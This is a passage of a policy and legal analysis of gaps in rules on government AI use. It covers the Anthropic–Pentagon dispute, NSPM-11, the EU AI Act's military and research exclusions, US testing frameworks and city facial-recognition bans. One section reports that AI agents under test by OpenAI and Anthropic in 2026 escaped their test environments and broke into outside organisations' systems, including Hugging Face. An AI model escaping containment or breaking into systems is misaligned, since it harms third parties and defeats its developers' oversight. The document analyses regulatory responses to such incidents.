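An "all lawful uses" clause already excludes illegal surveillance, so Anthropic's limit mattered only for surveillance that the law allows. Amodei gave the example of personal data that the government buys.

US law restricts the government more when it demands personal data than when it buys it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's long-term location history. But phone apps also collect locations, and data brokers sell them. An agency that buys from a broker isn't forcing anyone to hand over data, and government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* does not apply to such purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it used purchased phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. The NSA later acknowledged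 buying internet traffic records that included Americans' domestic communications. Both agencies are part of the Defense Department, which was negotiating with Anthropic.

This coverage gap lets an agency buy records without following the rules that bind it when it demands them. The gap mattered less when analysts had to piece the records together by hand. Amodei argued that AI can combine scattered details about a person's movements, browsing and associations into a full picture of their life, "automatically and at massive scale". If he is right, AI removes a practical limit on surveillance that had made a legal limit unnecessary.

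In May 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued a policy framework for data that intelligence agencies buy, which they call commercially available information. An agency that acquires sensitive data about Americans has to document why it needs the data, assess the privacy risks and restrict access. The framework does not require a warrant, and it lets each agency approve its own purchases. It covers only intelligence agencies, so it does not bind an ordinary military command or a civilian police agency that buys the same data.

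The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have gone further by stopping law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but that Congress ended without a Senate vote on it. The Biden White House opposed the bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could have continued buying the data. The bill would indeed have left those buyers unrestricted, but that is no reason to give a government that can arrest people the same access as an advertiser.

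### Who took over the work

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems earlier in February.

The parts of its contract that OpenAI published allowed the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's weapons limit was stricter because it applied whether or not the Pentagon's policy required human control. OpenAI said its contract applied the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, weaker policy would not loosen the limit.

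The original surveillance wording also relied on existing law, which allows agencies to buy data. After criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The company also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract. As written, the amended contract covers the purchases that worried Amodei, though the word "intentional" makes it debatable whether the ban applies to Americans' data that an agency collects while pursuing someone else.

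| Question | Anthropic's terms | Pentagon's demand | OpenAI's published terms, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad national security use, with two exceptions | All lawful uses | All lawful purposes, with stated limits |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Prohibited | Allowed where lawful | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited, including with bought data |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Allowed where lawful | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control |

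OpenAI also planned to run its own safety layer on the models. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked, and Anthropic later published his apology for the memo. After the amendment, the two companies' terms were closer than the public quarrel suggested. The Pentagon and Anthropic may also have been close to agreement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

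One Anthropic partner also replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and defence contractors began looking for ways to end their reliance on Anthropic. This documented substitution is not migration as defined here, because Anthropic's terms did not forbid the partner's FDA work and the customers left because of the government's ban.

No public evidence shows that an agency used a rival model for mass domestic surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon because Claude's terms ruled it out. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If the department had no such plans for any model, Anthropic's limits had not yet prevented anything, so there was no use to move to a rival model. Secrecy makes it hard to check whether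 the department had such plans. For these two uses, the evidence therefore supports only the lowest of the three grades, a coverage gap with no known migration.

### What is known about particular uses

Anthropic has confirmed some general military uses of Claude, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its use in specific missions is less certain, though press reports linked it to the operation of 3 January 2026 in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The episode also reached the courts. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Media reports that Anthropic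 put into the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture.

Judge Lin found that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it. The executive's question is documented, but accounts of Claude's role in the raid come from press reports. Even if accurate, those reports do not describe domestic surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

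The NSA's use of another Anthropic model is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that the company was a security threat. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports from around that time, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was still defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* described Mythos as in use at the NSA in June. The terms of that use are not public, so it is unknown whether the agency accepted the limits the Pentagon had rejected.

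### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the two statutes behind the designation have different routes for review. In the California case, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's measures on 26 March, and she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The older statute, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

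The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April, the judges declined to suspend the designation. In an order reproduced in MeriTalk's report, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

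Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion held that the 2018 law covers a supplier that manipulates a product to deny some of its functions, even with good intentions. The judges accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Anthropic's evidence that it could not switch off a model already in use did not resolve the issue, because the department would eventually need a newer one. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

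Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion and did not seem to fit a company that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a threat. The technology trade association CCIA agreed that the ruling reaches too far in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

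Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, but the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

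The government's ban also had gaps. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers. A contractor with a general licence could even use Claude to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation did not forbid this, though the Pentagon could do so separately.

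### How NSPM-11 levels the terms down

While the lawsuits continued, Trump signed NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's rules for national security AI. It requires agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company or adversary has the "capability" to block, shut down, weaken or substantially alter an AI system they rely on. *Harden It or Ship It*, an analysis by the law firm Ward & Berry, notes that the ban on altering systems applies to changes made without the government's knowledge and approval.

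Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors, so an agency could not comply by replacing Anthropic as the main contractor but keeping it as a subcontractor. Agencies can grant only narrow, temporary waivers. Breaking Defense links the waiver to the NSA's use of Mythos. It also quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as having "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute.

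The first clause covers a supplier's capabilities, and it is unclear whether a contractual promise counts as one. Anthropic could not disable Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and its usage limits depended on the Pentagon honoring the contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) nevertheless reads the termination clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Hegseth's January order is clearer because it requires "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts. For other agencies, much will depend on the wording of individual contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause".

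If agencies apply the policy as Crowell & Moring expects, suppliers' usage limits will no longer differ. Congress could have achieved the same uniformity by extending a limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons to every model the government uses. NSPM-11 instead pushes every supplier towards no limits beyond the law. Government users will then have no reason to switch suppliers to escape a restriction, so the leakage between suppliers will stop. But the benefit of the restriction will also disappear because no supplier's terms will prevent any lawful use, so R falls to zero in the formula for a partial rule's net benefit.

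Some differences may survive, because OpenAI's published contract contains its own limits, a waiver can keep a useful supplier in place, and a company can decline to sell to national security agencies. NSPM-11 also encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI. If an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer cannot switch the model off or see how the agency uses it.

### Who should set the limits

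Hegseth and Trump argued that elected leaders should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Unlike a president, a technology company's chief executive cannot be voted out. In practice, if every supplier sets its own conditions, a commander may also have to work out which model's terms allow an urgent operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policies.

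Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and described its limits as exceptions for broad areas of use. Because a developer has tested its model, it may know about failures that a customer has not yet seen. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that declines one kind of work but lets the buyer go elsewhere has much less power over the military than Hegseth's word "veto" implies, at least while other companies sell comparable models.

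The Pentagon and its cloud providers could test the reliability argument for the weapons limit. They already evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, so they could check for the failures Anthropic fears and publish at least a summary of the results. If the models passed, Anthropic's stated reason for the limit would be weaker.

Whether agencies should use bought data for surveillance is a political question that testing cannot settle. A vendor's limit is a poor permanent answer, because the vendor can drop it, cannot check compliance and can bind only its own customers. But the argument that elected government should decide instead is also weaker here, because Congress has not decided that agencies should be free to analyse bought data about Americans on a massive scale. Until it does, a supplier that refuses to help is not overriding a decision by Congress. A statute on buying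 and analysing such data would bind agencies whichever model they used and would settle much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

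## Exemptions in the EU AI Act and in US pre-release testing

The European Union's AI Act binds both public bodies and private companies, so a government customer cannot negotiate its duties away as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic's terms. But Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, excludes military and national security uses of AI, as well as most research.

The Act regulates finished *AI systems*, such as a program that screens job applicants, separately from the *general-purpose AI models* on which many of them run. The strictest duties for systems apply to a "high-risk" class that includes tools for education. For models, the strictest duties apply to the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risk". Their developers must address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An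 amending law postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The text of that law, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes several parts of Article 2 but not the exclusions for security and research.

### Companies outside the EU

Most of the Act's duties fall on *providers*, the companies or bodies that develop an AI system or model and market it, or put a system into service, under their own name. Article 2, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who does this in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, if they are located in the EU. Providers and deployers outside the EU are also covered if their system's output "is used in the Union".

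The rule on output targets outsourcing. Recital 22, an explanatory paragraph reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, describes an EU company that sends data to a contractor outside the EU, which runs a high-risk system there and sends back the results. Nobody has sold or operated the system in the EU, but the Act still applies, "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". On paper, a German company therefore can't escape the Act by having a subsidiary in Singapore score its job applicants, and the same is true of any work whose results come back to Europe. Enforcement will be harder against a foreign company with no sales or assets in the EU, which has little to lose from a fine.

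### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that any public body or private company markets, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor that builds or operates targeting software for an army, as well as the army itself. It depends on the system's purpose, whereas the US civilian rules exempt particular information systems and agencies.

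Under the purpose test, an intelligence agency that bought an ordinary recruitment program to rank applicants for clerical jobs would struggle to show that the program served exclusively national security. Article 2(3) also refers only to AI systems, while the research exclusions refer to both systems and models. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore seems to keep its duties for that model, even if a defence contractor builds an excluded system on top of it.

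Recital 24 explains what happens when the purpose changes. Suppose a contractor builds a tool that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage:

- While an army alone uses the tool, for military purposes, the Act does not apply.
- If the police borrow it to watch a demonstration, even for one weekend, the Act applies to that use. The police must make sure that the tool complies.
- If the contractor sells it to the army and the police from the start, the contractor must make sure that it complies. The army may still use it outside the Act.
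- If the tool began as a civilian product and the army adopts it, the army's use falls outside the Act.

Recitals are not binding on their own, but the words "exclusively" and "in so far" in Article 2(3) support the same results. The rule for borrowed tools looks hard to follow, because a police force may have no access to the training data or test results it would need to check software designed for an army.

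The exemption's scope also depends on the line between national security and ordinary public security. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points out that EU law defines the two in similar terms. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes them by the seriousness and nature of the threat. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. A developer can hardly apply that distinction when it first sells a product, years before anyone knows what threats the buyer will face.

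Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to matters such as border management. Vogiatzoglou considers this possible and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent, but she also sees a commercial obstacle. Security agencies depend on industry for much of their AI, and a supplier that also sells to police forces would have to maintain both a compliant and a non-compliant version, which may not be profitable. Her article documents no case of a government relabelling a civilian system to avoid the Act, so the evidence supports only the claim that the gap exists, not that governments are moving systems into it.

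### How the EU's top court limited an earlier exemption

On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice decided two cases about national laws that made telecom companies help the security services. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to order companies to hand over bulk records of who contacted whom, when and from where. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to store such records. The governments argued that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. They also argued that the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on confidential communications, does not cover state security activities.

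The Court held that a national security aim does not exempt private telecom companies from EU data law. When a state orders a company to store or hand over records, the company processes the data, so the directive applies and the Court can review the order. The ruling closed only part of the gap, because the directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on any company. That activity is left to national law.

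The Court still allowed some bulk surveillance. It ruled out the general and indiscriminate transfer of records to the security services, but let states order general storage for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.

The AI Act's wording may prevent the same result. The Court could treat the telecom companies separately from the state because the directive excluded only the state's own activities. Article 2(3) of the AI Act removes that distinction because its exclusion covers every type of entity. The broader wording was probably deliberate. According to Vogiatzoglou, member states responded to the 2020 rulings by seeking similar wording in a proposed ePrivacy Regulation in 2021, and almost the same text then appeared in the AI Act.

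Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion contradicts the Court's case law and that a future ruling might narrow it. That is possible, since the Court interprets security exceptions strictly and could read the word "exclusively" the same way. But the 2020 rulings interpreted a directive with different wording, and EU legislators are generally free to leave a subject unregulated. A challenger would have to show that the treaties themselves require the Act to cover contractors, which is harder to argue.

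In the meantime, data protection law protects people from some abuses when an AI system uses their data. Its national security exclusion is still subject to the 2020 rulings, so the law continues to apply if a contractor's system relies on personal data that private companies collected. It does not replace the AI Act's requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight, and it does not cover systems that use no personal data.

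The July 2026 amendments show that legislators could have made the military exemption in Article 2(3) conditional. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission relax some duties for high-risk AI in certain products, but only where other EU product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection". Article 2(3) has no such equivalence clause, so a member state can use military AI without adopting any comparable standard of its own.

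### What counts as research

Article 2 has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) covers AI developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's protein-folding model could qualify as long as researchers use it for nothing else. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing "in real world conditions". A company's next chatbot qualifies during training but not after release. An ordinary chatbot that a chemist uses in the laboratory qualifies under neither exclusion, because nobody developed it solely for research.

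Publishing can end the exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post their models or code on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face may take on the same obligations as Meta or Google. As a result, a university group that shares a small model may have duties under the Act even though a company that keeps a far more capable one to itself may have none.

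How long a company can rely on the Act's exclusion for testing is disputed. Developers often use new models internally before they release them, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the research group Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the exclusion ends when a company puts a system to work internally, unless the system serves scientific research alone. The argument rests on the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A summary by Apollo Research adds that the Act might cover a foreign developer that runs a system abroad and gives its output to staff in the EU.

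Pistillo accepts that the question is open. The "own use" wording applies to AI systems, but the duties on systemic risk apply to models that a provider places on the market. Recital 97 also suggests that the model duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that an AI agent writing code for its researchers fits that description. The counter-argument is that the code goes into the lab's next product, so the work is essential to something the lab sells.

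### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. The timing made this an early test of the research exclusion. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, and procedural rules on evaluating models and imposing fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its powers that month by demanding information on security and copyright from leading developers, which it did not name.

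OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also listed outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

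The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings in December or wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

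The companies' best defence is the text of Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before release. The European Commission's guidance, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exemption similarly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report serious incidents involving the most advanced models, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of models already on the market, and the OpenAI model was unreleased.

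An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face, one of the organisations the agents broke into, has customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why regulators want jurisdiction but does not establish that they have it. The Act's triggers include placing a model on the market, putting a system into service, and using its output in the Union, but not harm to an EU business. It would be strange to describe the victim of a break-in as a user of the intruder's output. The Commission might instead argue that an agent loose on the live internet was being tested in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such a test as a trial of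 a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agents to break out.

The Commission has a better argument based on how the companies managed risk. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell general-purpose models in the EU. Pistillo notes that the Act's accompanying code of practice calls for developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a covered model's life, including during development before release. If the model under test was an early version of one that later went on sale, the Commission can argue that this duty already applied during the test. The argument fails for a model that never reaches the market, unless a court accepts that internal use is enough to bring it under the Act.

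The companies have the stronger case on whether the Act covers testing as such, but the Commission has a reasonable case on how they managed the risks of models they planned to sell. Neither case depends on labs having moved work into a testing phase to avoid the Act, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic did so. Labs test models before release whether or not there is a law. The incidents show that activity in a coverage gap can do harm even when the leakage rate is zero.

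Küsters proposes a remedy that would leave most research free. The Commission could clarify, through the code of practice, guidance or a separate mechanism, how developers should report serious incidents during testing. Aviation has a similar practice, in which independent investigators look into crashes on test flights as well as on certified ones. The case for reporting is strong, because the public knows about the 2026 incidents largely through the companies' own disclosures. The Commission's scientific advisers worry that many others go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

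### Legal ways around the Act

Companies might also arrange their business to fit the exclusions. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, look for weaknesses in the Act as a security tester looks for weaknesses in software. They study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and sort it by the part of the Act that a company exploits:

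- **Scope.** A company runs its AI outside the EU and passes the output to a person there, who then makes a decision affecting someone in the EU. The company argues that only a human decision has entered the EU.
- **Exemptions.** A company classes commercial work as research and development, knowing that some of the resulting data or models may end up in its products.
- **Categories.** A company offers a tool for schools as a general-purpose model with education among its many uses, and so avoids the stricter duties for high-risk educational systems.

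Companies have a financial incentive to avoid the Act. Estimates cited by Yew and colleagues put the cost of bringing some systems into compliance as high as €400,000, and the added development cost at up to 17%. But some of these schemes may not work. Under Recital 22, the Act should prevent circumvention from abroad, so a court may see little difference between an AI's recommendation and one that a foreign employee approves without much thought. The school tool has a similar weakness, because a system's intended purpose under the Act depends partly on the provider's promotional material, and a company would find it hard to sell to schools without advertising to them.

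Shifting duties to customers may be easier, because the Act provides for it. A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes the provider. The original company then normally has to supply documentation and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should make that change. A school that makes the change anyway could therefore take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

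Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation of companies doing any of this in response to the Act. They support their hypotheses mainly with examples from other fields, such as Japan's use of a scientific research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. The lack of AI cases is weak evidence that companies are behaving well, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties and companies have had little reason to avoid them yet.

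### Pre-release testing in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, which led to a framework for testing models before release. Participation is voluntary, so the framework formally binds no developer. But the title of Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that developers may find it hard to refuse.

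The government had not published the framework by mid-October. Conner lists basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers, who has access to the document and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Outsiders cannot identify the framework's gaps without seeing the text, whereas lawyers can argue about the wording of the EU's contentious exclusions.

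The framework reportedly exempts US open-weight models. If so, it exempts the models for which pre-release testing matters most, because a developer cannot recall the trained parameters once people have downloaded them. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can still restrict access. The AI Act also has lighter rules for open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risk. There is no public evidence that a US developer released a model's parameters to avoid federal testing, and developers have other reasons to release them, such as attracting users.

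State laws bind developers, but only above certain sizes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any developer of such a model must publish some information when it releases one and must report critical safety incidents. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a threshold based on spending $100 million on computing power. Later amendments replaced this with California's thresholds, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

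SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. It expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, as Pistillo notes, so a company cannot avoid that duty by keeping a model unreleased. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, which prevents a company from falling below the revenue threshold by dividing its business among subsidiaries.

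The revenue test, however, leaves out some developers with dangerous capabilities. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model well above 10²⁶ operations and use it only for its own research. With no sales, it would have no duty under SB 53 to manage the risks of that internal use. The computing threshold can also miss capable models, because better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations. No developer is known to have limited its revenue or training runs to stay below either threshold. Keeping revenue under $500 million would be an expensive way to avoid writing a safety plan, so the law is more likely to miss small or new developers than those trying to escape it.

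## City bans on police facial recognition

Emails and a police department's own report show that officers in cities with bans on police facial recognition sent photographs to agencies outside the bans, which ran the searches for them. No public evidence shows that the federal AI memoranda, Anthropic's contract terms or the EU's AI Act similarly pushed restricted work to an exempt actor.

### How a face search works

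Police usually search for a face after a crime, when they have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera. Software compares the picture with a database of identified faces, such as booking photographs, and returns the closest candidates, which a person must judge. Under a draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), trained reviewers compare features such as ears, hairlines and scars. Other reviewers should check a possible match, and a supervisor has to approve it. The officer who requested the search then receives a report warning that the match alone does not justify an arrest.

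Live facial recognition runs all the time. It scans everyone who walks past a camera to find a few people, comparing each face with a watch list and raising an alert when it finds a likely match.

### What the three cities prohibited

Since July 2019, the San Francisco Administrative Code has made it unlawful for a city department, including the police, to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or information obtained from it. A department may keep a result it received by accident if it did not ask for the result and logs it in an annual report. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the ban does not cover businesses, private individuals, or federal agencies at airports and ports.

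San Francisco's ban, as amended by the Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), applies to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, that might not cover a match from another city's software. But in January 2021 the police department sent all its officers a bulletin saying that they could not use face recognition information from "city or non-city entities", with very narrow exceptions.

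Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) bars the city from using facial recognition, or information obtained from it, for criminal investigation, law enforcement or surveillance. The police can use it against an imminent threat or danger, but the city manager must approve this and promptly tell the council and the public.

The New Orleans city council banned facial recognition in late 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that detectives were getting face searches from the state police and the FBI while the city denied using them (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). In July 2022, after a rise in killings, the council let the police use the technology again to investigate 39 violent crimes (Insurance Journal, *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops*, 2022).

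A second ordinance followed in August. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council dropped a plan to require a judge's approval because the judges said they did not understand the technology well enough. Police send their requests to a state *fusion centre*, an office where law enforcement agencies share data, and must report them to the council every quarter. The rules cover searches of still images after a crime and do not allow live scanning.

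### Searches by neighbouring agencies

In May 2024, the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked other agencies to run face searches for them. Its documents came from public records requests and anonymous sources, according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024). San Francisco police requested at least five searches, none of which found a match. Austin police made at least 13 requests to one neighbouring department, and some led to arrests.

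The San Francisco Police Department (2023) had already described its requests in a letter to the city's Board of Supervisors. The letter lists four requests, but one covered two incidents, which probably explains the Post's figure of five. In May 2020, an officer investigating two robberies and an assault sent photographs to a fusion centre analyst on two occasions. In June 2021, a second officer sent images of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and then to police in neighbouring Daly City. After three bulletins asking for help, a San Francisco officer recognised the man without software.

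The first officer may not have known the rule, because the department held no training on it until September 2020, fourteen months after the ban took effect. That excuse is much weaker for the second officer, whose requests came nearly five months after the bulletin went to all staff.

Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that Austin officers asked police in Leander, a suburb half an hour's drive north with no ban, to run searches for them. Leander's police had an account with Clearview AI, a company that collects face images from the public internet. Austin officers emailed their requests to a Leander officer, David Wilson, who usually emailed back the results. Clearview forbids police customers to share their accounts, but Wilson could pass on a name without sharing his.

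All these counts are minimums, because they leave out telephone requests, emails that nobody kept or released, searches by agencies whose records the Post did not see, and searches that nobody explicitly requested. In 2020, San Francisco police circulated a photograph of a suspect in a shooting case, and the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, replied with a name from its face-matching software. Its director told The Markup, in *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, that the city's ban did not apply to the centre and that it ran such a search whenever it received an identification request. The police said several officers had recognised the suspect before the match arrived.

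Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, alleged that police send out such bulletins to hint that other agencies should run the search. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory", according to SFist. Boudin has not shown that officers intend this, but if the regional centre still does what its director described, a bulletin can lead to a face search regardless of intent.

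Nobody can calculate a leakage rate from these records. They give only a partial count of the searches that moved, and they don't show how many searches the ban stopped Austin's police from running themselves. If the ban caused all 13 Leander requests and stopped 20 searches in Austin, the leakage rate would be 0.65. If it stopped 1,300, the rate would be 0.01.

The records show that outside agencies ran searches the two cities had forbidden their own police to run. The conclusion that police asked them because of the bans is partly an inference, although in Austin the ban is the obvious explanation. Some requests might have gone to outside agencies even without a ban, as they did in New Orleans before 2020. A small force without its own software has good reason to ask a neighbouring force for help.

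### Project NOLA

The gap in New Orleans involved a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, which former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* reports that it has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses, churches and other private property, and that about 200 of them, mostly in the French Quarter and nearby districts, can match faces. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* puts the watch list at roughly 250 people. Some are wanted by police agencies, and Lagarde chose others himself because he thought they were involved in serious crime.

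When a camera found a match, Project NOLA sent an alert with the person's location to an app on officers' phones. Biometric Update counts at least 34 arrests after such alerts, none of which the police reported to the city council. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 because she thought they might break city law. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement the next month.

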